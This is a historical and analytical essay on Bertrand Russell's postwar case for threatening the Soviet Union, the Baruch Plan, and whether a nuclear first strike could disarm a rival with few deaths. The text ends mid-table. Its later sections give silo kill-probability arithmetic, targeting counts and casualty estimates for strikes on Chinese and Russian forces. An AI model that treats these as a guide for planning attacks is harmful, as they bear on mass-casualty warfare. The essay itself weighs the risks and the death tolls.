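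By 1947 Russell had a more definite demand. He wanted an alliance to insist on something like the Baruch Plan, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union had rejected. In a speech to the Royal Empire Society in London on 3 December 1947, he proposed telling the Soviet government that "if you will not join us we shall go to war with you". He was "inclined to think that Russia would acquiesce", and in another speech at about the same time he called this highly probable. If the Soviets refused, he thought a war in the next year or two might be short enough to avoid utter ruin, because only one side would have atomic bombs.

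Harold Nicolson, a writer and former member of Parliament, was in the audience at the Royal Empire Society. In his column *Marginal Comment*, Nicolson (1947) reported that Russell had dismissed compulsion as undesirable because it would mean a third world war, and had then recommended it as a last resort. Some of the liberals present were shocked. Nicolson wondered who would decide which nations were the good ones.

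### From a threat that would work to a threat that would fail

Perkins distinguishes three policies that people have attributed to Russell. In the first, the West attacks regardless of what the Soviets do. In the other two, the West threatens war if the Soviets refuse international control, and the only difference is whether the person recommending the threat thinks the Soviets will probably give in or probably refuse. Perkins considers all three forms of preventive war, meaning a war started to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. He thinks the expectation matters morally, because someone who expects the threat to work does not believe he is recommending a war.

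According to Perkins, Russell never called for war outright, publicly favored a threat he expected to work from 1945 to 1947, and became doubtful in 1948. The main texts run as follows:

| Date | Text | What Russell proposed | Did he expect the Soviets to give in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | Letter to Brenan | War outright, though he would not advocate it | Not relevant |
| October 1945 | "Humanity's Last Chance" | Join a confederation or face war | He thought they might, after hesitating |
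| December 1947 | London speeches | Accept international control or face war | Probably |
| March 1948 | Article in *The New Leader* | The same threat | He gave no opinion |
| May 1948 | Letter to Walter Marseille | War if they refused, preferably after a delay | No |
| November 1948 | Talk at Westminster School | Strengthen the West so that the Soviets would not attack | He hoped so but was doubtful |
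| September 1949 | Article in *The New Leader* | Insist on control, even to the point of war | He thought a stronger West might make them more amenable |

He was discouraged in early 1948, when Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia in February and the Soviets began to interfere with traffic into Berlin in the spring. In an April article in the magazine *Horizon*, he ranked the outcomes he considered possible, from best to worst: an agreement to divide the world into two zones, an early war that America won, a Russian victory, and a draw that would lead to yet another war. He expected a war because he doubted that anyone could persuade the Soviets that they would lose.

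Russell took his most extreme position in a letter of 5 May 1948 to Walter Marseille, a California psychiatrist who had sent him a plan for imposing inspection on the Soviet Union. Military strategists had told Russell that neither air power nor atomic bombs could keep the Soviet army from reaching the English Channel. He expected the Soviets to send almost the whole educated population of Western Europe to labor camps, where most would die. He also expected that the first atomic bombs would have to fall on Western Europe, since Russia would be out of reach, and that the Soviets would destroy every big town in England. He was sure that America would eventually win, but he thought Western Europe might take centuries to recover. "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while," he wrote. He wanted to wait a few years if the West could use the time to prepare a defense of Germany and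 Italy, and he added, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war."

In less than three years, his estimate of the harm had grown from one or two brief wars to the ruin of half a continent. The later estimate was much closer to what American planners expected at the time.

Perkins's account of the change is broadly right, but Russell was less optimistic in 1947 than his speeches suggest. On 24 November, nine days before he told the Royal Empire Society that Russia would probably acquiesce, he wrote to Albert Einstein that the hope of peace was slender and lay "in frightening Russia". He may have changed his mind in those nine days, or he may have thought that a threat has to be made confidently. Either way, his public statements are a poor guide to how likely he thought the Soviets were to give in.

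### What the ultimatum amounted to

Scholars disagree about whether Russell advocated preventive war. The philosopher Douglas Lackey read "Humanity's Last Chance" as a fairly straightforward call for one. He argued that an ultimatum telling a great power to give up its sovereignty is hardly different from a decision to attack, because no great power would accept it. Perkins replied that Russell was asking for much less. The Soviets would have lost the right to arm themselves and make war, but they could have stayed socialist, and Perkins thought even an unwelcome treaty was far better than losing an atomic war.

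Blitz thinks that even Perkins concedes too much. He compares Russell to a police officer who warns a suspect that he could face the death penalty unless he confesses. The officer wants a confession, whereas a prosecutor who asks for the death penalty after the verdict wants an execution. Blitz argues that Russell wanted the Soviets to accept international control and used the prospect of war to get it. On this view, Russell's policy was a conditional threat, even though the threat might fail.

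Perkins, in *Russell and Preventive War*, answered that Blitz's wording makes the proposal sound too mild. It suggests that the Soviets faced only a threat, whereas Russell meant the West to fight if they refused. Russell confirmed this in a 1959 BBC interview, saying that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". Another Russell scholar, Bone, has observed that threatening the Soviets was logically never very far from supporting a strike on them if they refused.

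The best-known public episode shows how easily listeners missed the condition Russell attached to war. At Westminster School in London in November 1948, someone asked him about Britain's chances of surviving another war. He answered that if the Soviets kept up their aggressive policy, the choices were war before they had atomic bombs, a far worse war afterwards, or submission. He clearly preferred the early war. Nigel Lawson, a pupil who later became Britain's finance minister, remembered the talk as a plea for an American nuclear attack. But Blitz points out that Russell had earlier spoken of strengthening the West to prevent war.

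Perkins and Blitz both accept that Russell's plan would have avoided a war only if the Soviets gave in, and that otherwise the West would have had to fight the war he was trying to prevent or admit that it had been bluffing.

### Einstein and von Neumann

Einstein agreed with Russell about the need for a world government but not about how to get one. In the November 1947 *Atlantic Monthly*, he proposed inviting the Soviet Union to join and, if it declined, starting without it. The founders would have to design the organization so that the Soviets could join later.

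That same month Einstein read an article in which Russell wanted an American-led alliance to force the Soviets to accept inspection. *Russell, Einstein and the Philosophy of Non-Absolute Pacifism* (Blitz, 2000) reconstructs their exchange from Einstein's marked copy. Einstein objected that the Baruch Plan made immediate demands on the Soviets but let the Americans decide when to hand over their bombs. He thought the Soviet leaders also feared that large numbers of Western inspectors might destabilize their regime. He didn't want America to lead, because too many Americans already felt superior, and he warned that Russell's account of Soviet motives would increase the danger of a preventive war. Russell answered that trying to conciliate the Soviets was useless. He had supported appeasing Germany before 1939 and did not want to repeat the mistake.

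Blitz defends Russell by arguing that governments have given up sovereignty to international bodies only after great wars, and that Einstein's proposed union without the Soviets would have left the main obstacle in place. Such a union would certainly not have stopped the Soviet bomb test of 1949. But Einstein's proposal, unlike an ultimatum, could have failed without anyone being killed.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had helped design the first atomic bombs, is the usual example of someone who wanted to attack outright. Books on the period quote him as saying of the Soviet Union, "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?" Blitz contrasts this with Russell's threat because von Neumann was proposing an attack that the Soviets could not prevent by agreeing to anything.

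The evidence for the remark is thin, though. Blitz traces it through William Poundstone's *Prisoner's Dilemma* and an earlier biography by Steve Heims to an article by Clay Blair in *Life*, published in February 1957, a few weeks after von Neumann's death. Blair wrote that von Neumann was making the remark in 1950, when the Soviets already had the bomb, but named no occasion and nobody who had heard it. Blair also reported that von Neumann had earlier wanted to use the bomb before the Soviets could build their own. That fits with von Neumann's 1955 testimony to a Senate committee, in which he called himself violently anti-Communist and more militaristic than most people. He probably did favor a strike, but the famous sentence is a reporter's recollection of his talk and shouldn't be read as a considered proposal.

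### Would the Soviets have believed the threat?

It is usually harder to make a government do something than to keep it from doing something. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *Arms and Influence* (1966). To deter an attack, a state can announce how it would respond and then wait, possibly forever. The other side only has to stay where it is, and it can claim that it never meant to attack. To compel a change, the state must set a deadline, and the other side must visibly back down. The other side also needs some assurance that giving in won't soon lead to another demand.

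Russell's ultimatum would have run into every one of these problems. He wanted to give the Soviets time for mature consideration, which they could have spent working on their bomb. If they had let in inspectors and stopped that work, they would have been helpless against the next American demand while America kept its own bombs. They would also have had to back down publicly. George Kennan, the American diplomat who proposed containing Soviet expansion patiently instead of threatening war, warned in 1947 that tactless threats could leave the Kremlin unable to yield even when yielding was the sensible choice. Blitz considers it a weakness in Russell's case that he apparently never answered Kennan.

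Nicolson also saw that an atomic monopoly works only if every other government believes that the country will use the bomb. He had overlooked this difficulty fifteen years earlier, in his novel about a peaceful country that alone has an atomic bomb. An aggressive country might well convince the others, but a peaceful one would find it harder because it has scruples, and Nicolson thought everyone could see the guilt that many Americans felt about Hiroshima. The United States also cut its armed forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to around 1.5 million two years later, which suggested that it wasn't preparing to enforce an ultimatum.

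Stalin, the Soviet leader, also claimed not to be impressed by the bomb itself. In September 1946 he told the journalist Alexander Werth that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and that there weren't enough of them to decide a war. He would have said this whether or not it was true, but he was right about the numbers. He had reason to know, because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the wartime bomb project who spied for the Soviets, had given them figures on American uranium and plutonium production.

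Russell's letter to Marseille suggests another reason the Soviets might not have believed the threat. He wanted many nations to make it together, and the West European members of such an alliance would have been the first to suffer if the threat failed. The Soviets would have known that these governments had strong reason to back out as the deadline approached.

A threat can still work when the other side thinks it is probably a bluff. After their country's losses in the war with Germany, Soviet leaders might have been unwilling to risk even a small chance of atomic war. Stalin was often cautious when he met firm resistance. But he could have signed an agreement and gone on building the bomb in secret. Without spies in the Soviet Union, the Americans would have needed inspectors throughout the country for years, backed by a constant threat of war.

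In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 military threats made between 1918 and 2001 to change another state's behavior. Threats by states with nuclear weapons succeeded no more often than threats by states without them. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat works best when the state making it could take what it demands by force, or could carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Nuclear weapons are poorly suited to seizing anything, and using them would also do the user great harm.

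Matthew Kroenig reached a more favorable conclusion in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He studied 52 pairs of nuclear-armed states facing each other in crises and found that the side with more warheads was more likely to get its way. Both sides had the bomb in all of these cases, so none involved a monopoly. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data include threats against states without nuclear weapons, but almost no demands comparable to asking a great power to give up its most important weapons program. Their reasoning is more useful for judging 1947 than their averages are. The United States could not have seized the Soviet atomic program because it didn't know where most of it was, and carrying out the threat would have meant losing Western Europe for a time.

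### What the monopoly won

The United States never issued Russell's ultimatum, but its leaders hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. *The Foundations of a New World Order*, a study of how the bomb affected American foreign policy, quotes Secretary of War Henry Stimson's view that the Soviets needed American help and industry, and that America would soon have a unique weapon. The bomb helped end the war before the Soviets could invade Japan, so the Americans could occupy the country alone. Stalin still wanted to land troops on Hokkaido, the northernmost main island, but gave up after President Truman firmly refused him on 18 August 1945.

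Getting the Soviets out of places they already held proved harder. At a conference in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes hoped the bomb would give him leverage over Romania and Bulgaria. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket and conceded nothing important. Communist governments took over most of Eastern Europe during the American nuclear monopoly.

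Iran looks like an exception. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran past an agreed deadline in March 1946 and left by May. Truman later claimed to have sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had complained to the United Nations and promised the Soviets an oil concession, so the bomb may have had little to do with their leaving.

The Berlin blockade was the clearest test of whether threats could work. In June 1948 the Soviets closed the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, which lay deep inside their zone of Germany. The United States moved about sixty B-29 bombers to Britain, and newspapers treated them as atomic bombers, although they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. The Soviets reopened the routes only in May 1949, after an airlift had kept more than two million people supplied and a Western trade embargo had hurt the Soviet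 zone.

But the Soviets did not shoot down the transport planes, even though doing so could have starved the city into surrender, probably partly because they feared a war with the only atomic power. The bomb may well have protected the airlift even though it had failed to open the roads, as Schelling's distinction would suggest. The historian David Holloway described a similar pattern across the whole period in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994). He thought the American bomb made Stalin more careful about using force, because he feared starting a war, but also less willing to compromise, because he feared looking weak.

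All this is only indirect evidence of how Stalin would have responded to an open ultimatum with a deadline. An ultimatum might have frightened him more than bombers in Britain did, but the demands would also have been much greater than free passage to Berlin.

### The offer of shared control

In September 1945 Stimson had second thoughts about using the bomb as leverage. He advised Truman to approach the Soviets directly about sharing control of it, and warned that they would only grow more distrustful if America kept negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". The cabinet was divided, and Truman eventually took the matter to the United Nations.

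The American proposal began with a report that the government published in March 1946. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, headed the committee responsible for it. Most of the ideas came from a group of advisers under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, and above all from the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. The advisers thought inspection alone would fail. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so inspectors would always be trying to guess what the government running the plant intended.

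The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own or control the world's uranium and carry out all the dangerous work itself, including mining, enriching uranium and making plutonium. Countries could still do research and run less dangerous reactors. The arrangement would make cheating much easier to recognize, because a government would break the rules just by running its own uranium mine or enrichment plant. Inspectors would not have to establish what it was for.

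The authority would spread its plants among many countries. A government could still seize the plants on its territory, but everybody would notice at once, and it would need perhaps a year to make a useful number of bombs. Other countries could use that time to seize the plants on their own territory and arm themselves. The report relied on this warning time and included no punishments.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Baruch added demands for swift and certain punishment of any country that broke the rules, and for an end to the veto in such cases. The veto let the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each block a decision in the UN Security Council. Without it, the Soviets could have been outvoted on their own punishment, since most UN members sided with the United States.

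Acheson disliked the additions. He wrote in his memoirs that the Soviets could see the punishment clause only as an attempt to turn the United Nations into an alliance behind an American threat of war. Russell liked the plan because he saw it as the beginning of a world government that could enforce its decisions.

Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that every country sign a treaty banning the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy any it had within three months. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviets were doing. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviets would have opened their mines and plants while America still had bombs. The Soviets later said they would accept some inspection,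 but only at agreed sites, so inspectors could not have found a secret plant.

Neither country acted as though it expected an agreement. The United States tested two atomic bombs at Bikini in the Pacific that July, during the talks. In August Truman signed a law that restricted the sharing of atomic secrets, even with Britain. Soviet scientists started up their first reactor on 25 December. Five days later the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan still had to pass the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto.

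### Could any version have been accepted?

Baruch's changes certainly made refusal easier, and many critics have blamed him, but the veto probably mattered less than both sides pretended. If a great power had broken the treaty, the others would have had to decide whether to go to war with it, whatever the voting rules. Even without the veto clause, Einstein's two objections would have remained, because the Soviets would still have had to admit foreign inspectors and trust the Americans to give up their bombs later.

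The historian Barton Bernstein concluded in *The Quest for Security* (1974) that neither country was prepared to take the risks the other required. Holloway puts more weight on Stalin, who within two weeks of Hiroshima ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. Holloway thinks Stalin would have wanted one even if the Americans had approached him earlier and more generously. Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, in *The Atomic Bomb and the Origins of the Cold War* (2008), stress the discovery of a Soviet atomic spy ring in Canada. The discovery became public in February 1946, a month before the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and made it much harder for any American leader to propose sharing secrets.

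These explanations are compatible, and together they make a deal look very unlikely. Stalin might have signed a ban that lacked serious inspection, but Congress would not have given up the bomb on those terms. The Americans also had reason to disarm last, because the bomb was their main counterweight to the Soviet army. Inspection strict enough to satisfy Congress would have opened the Soviet police state to foreigners. Stalin had no reason to accept that in 1946, when he could expect to have his own bomb in a few years if he kept negotiating.

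Even if both governments had accepted the plan, the United States would not have gained control of the world. It would have given up its lead for a share in an authority that governed a single technology, and every country would have kept its own army and government. The plan was the only proposal of the period that might have kept atomic weapons out of Soviet hands without a war or the threat of one.

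## Can a nuclear first strike disarm a rival and kill few people?

Once the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, an American attack would have had to destroy them before the Soviets could use them. Bombers would have had to hit air bases and missile sites, which was in one respect a smaller job than wrecking a country's industry, as the war plans of the 1940s required. But they would have had to hit nearly all of them, since each weapon they missed could destroy a city. Analysts have since described strikes on missile silos that would kill fewer than a thousand people. Those estimates hold only if the attacker knows where every weapon is and destroys it on the ground, and no country could count on doing that to China or Russia today.

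### Kaysen's small first strike

In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, demanded that the Western powers settle the status of West Berlin by December. In August East Germany began building a wall around West Berlin. American plans called for ground troops to force open the roads to the city if the Soviets blocked them again. If the troops lost, the next step in the plans was general nuclear war.

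The plan for that war was the Single Integrated Operational Plan, or SIOP-62. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961) summarized it for the White House. Given a little over a day's warning, the United States would have launched about 2,300 aircraft and missiles, carrying some 3,400 nuclear weapons, at 1,077 aimpoints in the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe. It would have bombed China even if China had stayed out of the war. The planners expected to kill 54 percent of the Soviet population and 16 percent of China's within three days.

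In June 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff estimated that U.S. war plans would kill about 108 million people in the Soviet Union and 104 million in China, according to Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011). The Soviet figure is forty times what General Harmon's committee had expected from the atomic attack planned in 1949. Kaysen questioned whether this was an appropriate response to the defeat of three divisions on the German border. He also pointed out that so large an attack would be easy to detect. The Soviets would have time to launch some of their weapons, and official estimates put American casualties at 16 million or more.

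Kaysen's alternative was a surprise raid on the weapons that could reach the United States. He counted 88 aimpoints: 46 home bases of Soviet bombers, 26 bases where the bombers would stop on their way to America, and 16 aimpoints for intercontinental missiles, two at each of at most eight sites. The stopover bases could be hit an hour later, which left 62 aimpoints for the first wave. Twenty-one of these were close enough to another target for one bomber to hit both, so 41 bombers would be enough. Kaysen assumed that a quarter of the force would turn back or crash, so 55 would set out.

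The bombers would cross the Soviet border at many points, flying low to avoid radar, and drop all their bombs within fifteen minutes of one another. The bombs would explode in the air to limit fallout. Kaysen thought the first wave might kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, and probably not much more than 500,000.

| | SIOP-62, full force | Kaysen's raid |
|---|---|---|
| Aimpoints | 1,077 | 88 |
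| Aircraft and missiles | About 2,300 | 55 bombers in the first wave |
| Soviet deaths | About 108 million | Probably around 500,000 in the first wave |
| American casualties | At least 16 million | 5 to 13 million deaths if a few megatons hit cities |

The last entry in the table was the plan's weak point. The whole Soviet long-range force carried between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons of explosive power (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT). Kaysen calculated that if only a few megatons survived the raid and fell on American cities, 5 to 13 million Americans would die, because a handful of large bombs could practically wipe out New York and Chicago. He assumed each Soviet intercontinental missile carried a seven-megaton warhead, so one or two surviving missiles could have killed about ten times as many people as the raid itself.

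Kaysen did not expect the first wave to destroy every Soviet bomber and missile. Some bombers might be in the air or on unfamiliar bases, and missile submarines might be at sea. The raid would also leave the shorter-range missiles aimed at Western Europe for later American attacks. He therefore wanted the United States to hold back most of its force, spare Soviet cities, and tell Khrushchev that those cities would stay safe as long as he didn't strike American cities. Kaysen admitted that he could only speculate whether this would work on a government that had just come under nuclear attack.

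Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, describes what happened to the idea. President Kennedy received a summary on 19 September and asked his generals whether a limited first strike was feasible. The next day General Thomas Power, who commanded the bombers and would have had to carry out the raid, told him he doubted the latest intelligence, which put the number of Soviet launch pads for intercontinental missiles at only about twenty. Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, answered in October by defending SIOP-62. Khrushchev had meanwhile begun to back away from his deadline, which he dropped on 17 October. According to a summary of Digital Commonwealth's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Carl Kaysen, 1986* (1986), Kaysen later said that he and his colleague Henry Rowen had never urged the government to adopt the plan.

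The United States has probably never had a better chance to disarm a nuclear rival than when Kennedy was president. The Soviet Union had few intercontinental missiles, which stood in the open and took a long time to prepare for launch. Lemnitzer told Kennedy that crews on routine standby might need up to three hours to launch one, although crews on alert with fueled missiles could do it in five to ten minutes. Even so, the American first-strike plan depended on dozens of bombers reaching their targets undetected.

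### The arithmetic of hard targets

The Soviet targets of 1961 were soft, meaning that a bomb could destroy them without landing very close. During the 1960s both superpowers moved most of their land-based missiles into silos, which are concrete shafts in the ground with heavy lids. A warhead has to explode near a silo to destroy it. The distance within which it succeeds is its lethal radius. The usual measure of accuracy is the circular error probable, or CEP, which is the radius of the circle within which half the shots fall. If the misses scatter in a bell curve around the aimpoint, the chance that one warhead destroys the target is:

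1 − 0.5^((lethal radius / CEP)²)

When a warhead's lethal radius equals its CEP, it has a 50 percent chance of destroying its target. If the lethal radius is 200 meters and the CEP is 100 meters, the ratio is 2 and its square is 4, so the warhead fails with a probability of 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent, and succeeds 94 percent of the time. If the attacker sends two warheads, the chance that both fail is 0.4 percent, so the chance of success is 99.6 percent.

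Suppose two warheads have a 99.61 percent chance of destroying a silo. An attacker that fires 300 warheads at 150 silos then has about a 56 percent chance of destroying them all (0.9961^150) and a 44 percent chance of missing at least one. A third warhead for each silo would raise the chance of complete success to 96 percent, but would bring the total to 450 warheads. These figures assume that every warhead works. If one in ten is a dud, an attack with two warheads per silo has only about a 2 percent chance of destroying every silo, and on average it leaves three or four missiles.

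Under the formula, better guidance also matters more than bigger bombs. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of the explosive power, so doubling the radius takes a bomb eight times as powerful. Halving the CEP has the same effect on the ratio without a more powerful bomb. Alternatively, an attacker whose missiles become twice as accurate can destroy just as many silos with bombs an eighth as powerful.

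Missile guidance has become much more accurate. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 policy brief by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, says that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 percent chance of destroying a hard silo in 1985 and has about a 90 percent chance now. The formula implies that the ratio of lethal radius to CEP has increased about fivefold.

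Blair and Chen (2006) report in *The Fallacy of Nuclear Primacy* that American commanders during the Cold War had orders to be able to destroy 70 to 90 percent of Soviet targets in each category, and generally thought they could not carry out a completely disarming strike. Even those goals required many weapons. As late as 1991, the war plan assigned 69 warheads to a single radar at Pushkino, north of Moscow, because the interceptors it controlled might have shot many of them down.

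### From millions of deaths to hundreds

*The End of MAD?* (Lieber and Press, 2006) argued that the United States was close to being able to disarm Russia and China with a first strike. "MAD" stands for mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing an attack. Lieber and Press applied the kind of calculation described above to the whole Russian arsenal, using the same models that Cold War analysts had used to show that a disarming strike was impossible. In those models, such a strike could now succeed, because American missiles had become more accurate while Russia's forces had shrunk and decayed.

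Their conclusion depended heavily on surprise. They thought an attack would have a reasonable chance of success against Russian forces in their ordinary peacetime condition, but would probably fail against forces already on alert. A government that wanted to use this advantage would have to attack during a quiet period, when it had the least reason to.

In 2009 Lieber and Press simulated attacks on China's silos, then about twenty, to estimate how many people would die. Press, who taught at Dartmouth College, told its student newspaper that high-yield weapons would cause about 3 million civilian casualties and low-yield ones fewer than 700 (The Dartmouth, *Prof. urges U.S. to keep certain nukes*, 2009). Fallout explains most of the difference. A large explosion at ground level sucks up earth, which becomes radioactive and comes down over hundreds of miles. A small explosion high enough to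 keep its fireball off the ground produces almost no local fallout.

The estimate drew several replies in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010. In *The Counterforce Fantasy*, former Pentagon official Lodal noted that Lieber and Press gave the attack more than a 95 percent chance of destroying every silo. He saw little value in this because China also had mobile missiles, bombers and submarines. He added that a country could hide a bomb on a pleasure boat.

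In the same exchange, Hans Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Ivan Oelrich questioned whether the small bombs would destroy the silos. A small explosion produces a shorter blast wave, which needs a higher peak pressure to do the same damage. An explosion in the air also sends much less shock into the ground than one at the surface, and it digs no crater. Lieber and Press answered that pressure alone could crush the lid of a silo, and that McKinzie had earlier described Russian silos as vulnerable to airbursts. They had assumed that China's silos could withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch, but they calculated that the attack would kill fewer than 1,000 people even if the silos could withstand 5,000.

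Outsiders can't determine how hard China's silos were. Kristensen and his colleagues also objected that the most accurate American weapons, bombs and cruise missiles, were slow, while the fast ballistic missiles were less accurate. Lieber and Press partly conceded this. The United States had only twenty B-2 stealth bombers, and Kristensen and his colleagues expected them to need several waves over several hours, flying about 600 miles over Chinese territory. China could have launched its missiles in that time. Lieber and Press wanted the next generation of weapons to be both fast and accurate. Since 2020 the United States has carried a small number of low-yield warheads on some of its submarine missiles. The estimate of 700 deaths therefore better describes what a future force might do than what a president could have ordered in 2009.

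Lieber and Press (2016) argued in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* that conventional weapons, which might seem an even cleaner option, leave too little room for error. The largest American bunker-busting bomb has the power of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon. A conventional bomb has to hit a silo directly, and bad weather or jamming can make it miss.

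### Why some weapons would survive

The victim may launch its own missiles before the attacker's arrive. A missile from the American Midwest takes 25 to 30 minutes to reach Russia, long enough for Russian radars and satellites to detect it and for the government to respond this way, which is called launch on warning. Submarine missiles fired from nearby can arrive in about fifteen minutes or less, but until the 1990s they weren't good enough to destroy silos. Blair and Chen thought that the Trident D-5, which the United States began deploying in 1992, had made launch on warning practically impossible for Russia. They still considered it foolhardy for an American president to rely on that, because the two sides' timelines differed by only a few seconds to a few minutes.

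A country can increase the risk of mass death by acquiring the ability to disarm others, even if nobody plans an attack. A government that fears losing its missiles on the ground has a strong reason to put them on alert in a crisis, which leaves its leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning of attack is real. Blair and Chen warned that this could cause an accidental nuclear war.

A single error, such as a flaw in the fuze or a mistaken estimate of how hard the silos are, can also affect the whole attack. The calculation for 150 silos leaves this out because it assumes that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. Suppose the real CEP is 150 meters instead of 100. Each warhead then has a 71 percent chance of destroying its silo, two aimed at the same silo have a 91 percent chance, and about thirteen of the 150 missiles survive instead of fewer than one. Shared errors make both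 complete success and wholesale failure more likely than the calculation suggests. The attacker can't find out which to expect by testing, because no country can rehearse firing hundreds of missiles at another country's silos.

Accuracy is useless against a mobile launcher that has moved. In the *Foreign Affairs* exchange, James Acton, a physicist and nuclear policy analyst, cited the 1991 Gulf War, in which American aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraqi mobile missile launchers without one confirmed kill. Lieber and Press replied that finding a launcher briefly was easier than following it, and that tracking mattered less with a nuclear weapon. They calculated that an attacker with a five-kiloton warhead would only need to know the launcher's position to within half a mile. But using many such warheads, perhaps near towns and roads, would raise the death toll.

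More recent wars show that attackers have improved. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Israel's campaign against Iran in June 2025. Israel had spent years infiltrating the Iranian military and had smuggled drones into the country. It claimed to have destroyed 120 missile launchers, a third of Iran's force. Iran fired 150 ballistic missiles in its first two waves and only tens in the next ones. This was a great success in a conventional war, but if those 150 missiles had carried nuclear warheads, they would have destroyed Israel.

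Submarines are the hardest weapons to find once they are at sea, but they are not always safe. According to the Belfer Center brief, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during parts of the Cold War. AI-based tracking may make submarines easier to find, and better missile defense may stop more of the missiles they launch.

Analysts disagree about how many surviving weapons are enough to deter an attack. In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?*, an exchange of letters (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007), Tom Sauer argued that one accurate weapon is enough if the attacker cannot destroy it, because he could hardly imagine any American interest worth the loss of a major city. Lieber and Press doubted that the mere possibility of retaliation had restrained leaders much in the past. They may be right about how leaders behave, but retaliation against one city could kill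 hundreds of thousands of people, so Sauer's standard is the relevant one for anyone who wants to keep deaths low.

### China and Russia in 2025 and 2026

China no longer has the small nuclear force that Lieber and Press modeled in 2009. It has built about 330 new silos, most of them in three large fields in its northern deserts, and will have about 350 in all. The Pentagon estimated in December 2025 that more than a hundred of the new silos held missiles. It also estimated that China had just over 600 warheads and expected the number to pass 1,000 by 2030.

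Silos are easy to see from space, and private researchers found China's new silo fields on commercial satellite pictures. CSIS calculated that none of China's silo-based missiles would have survived an accurate American nuclear strike in 2025, and that only two or three would survive one in 2035, even if China kept missiles with warheads in all the new silos. China could avoid losing them by launching on warning, but it had only three early-warning satellites. Its six missile submarines are noisy, and from the waters where they are safest, their missiles can't reach most of the United States.

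CSIS found that very few of China's mobile missiles would survive a surprise attack in peacetime, when they sit in garages at known bases. In a crisis, CSIS assumes, China would send them to underground sites in the countryside. As many as 22 launchers, with slightly fewer than 30 working warheads in total, might then survive an American strike in the 2030s. According to an article in American Affairs, a 300-kiloton warhead would kill about 200,000 people at once in a large American city, and forty of them would kill 8 million. At that rate, 30 warheads would kill 6 million, and the warheads CSIS describes are larger, at 425 kilotons.

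The attack would also use up much of the American arsenal. Firing two warheads at each of 350 silos would take 700 warheads. The United States deploys about 1,700 on its missiles and bombers, and CSIS assumes that the country would have to hold back half of them to deter Russia. That would leave about 150 for the mobile missiles, submarine bases, airfields and command posts. With the accuracy assumed earlier and no duds, the 700 warheads would have a 25 percent chance of destroying all the silos. CSIS concluded that trying to exploit the American advantage would be dangerous for the United States.

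Russia is a harder target than China. In 2025 it had about 330 intercontinental missiles, more than half of them on mobile launchers, and 12 missile submarines. One submarine of the newer Borei class can carry 96 warheads, so a single one that survived could do more damage than all the weapons CSIS expects to survive in China. Russia has also built new early-warning radars since Blair and Chen wrote about the gaps in its coverage. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February 2026, and inspections under it had stopped years earlier, so each country must now rely on its own satellites and spies to find the other's weapons.

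Russian bombers have proved more exposed. In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in cargo trucks, drove them close to several air bases and hit about forty aircraft. CSIS cites estimates that the attack damaged or destroyed up to 70 percent of Russia's working strategic bombers. Ukraine did this without nuclear weapons and with very little collateral damage. But the attack took 18 months to prepare and left Russia's missiles and submarines untouched.

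Even a strike aimed only at Russia's nuclear forces could kill many people. In *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan* (2001), McKinzie and colleagues calculated that attacking these forces with about 1,300 American warheads would kill 8 to 12 million people, largely through fallout. Russia had a larger arsenal then, and airbursts would reduce the number of deaths. But many military nuclear targets are in cities, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, so an attacker can't avoid cities just by leaving them off the target list. A strike on Russia's military leadership, for example, would mean bombing Moscow.

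### Smoke from burning cities

The largest estimates of deaths from nuclear war come from its effect on the climate. Cities contain a lot of wood, plastic, fuel and asphalt, and a nuclear explosion can set many square miles of them on fire at once. A hot enough fire carries soot into the stratosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. Sunlight heats the soot, which makes it rise further, and it can stay there for years. The soot blocks sunlight, so temperatures and rainfall drop and harvests fail in countries far from the war.

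Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*, combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would starve. They assumed that international trade in food would stop. Three of their scenarios show the range:

| Weapons used on cities | Soot in the stratosphere | Direct deaths | People without food by the end of the second year |
|---|---|---|---|
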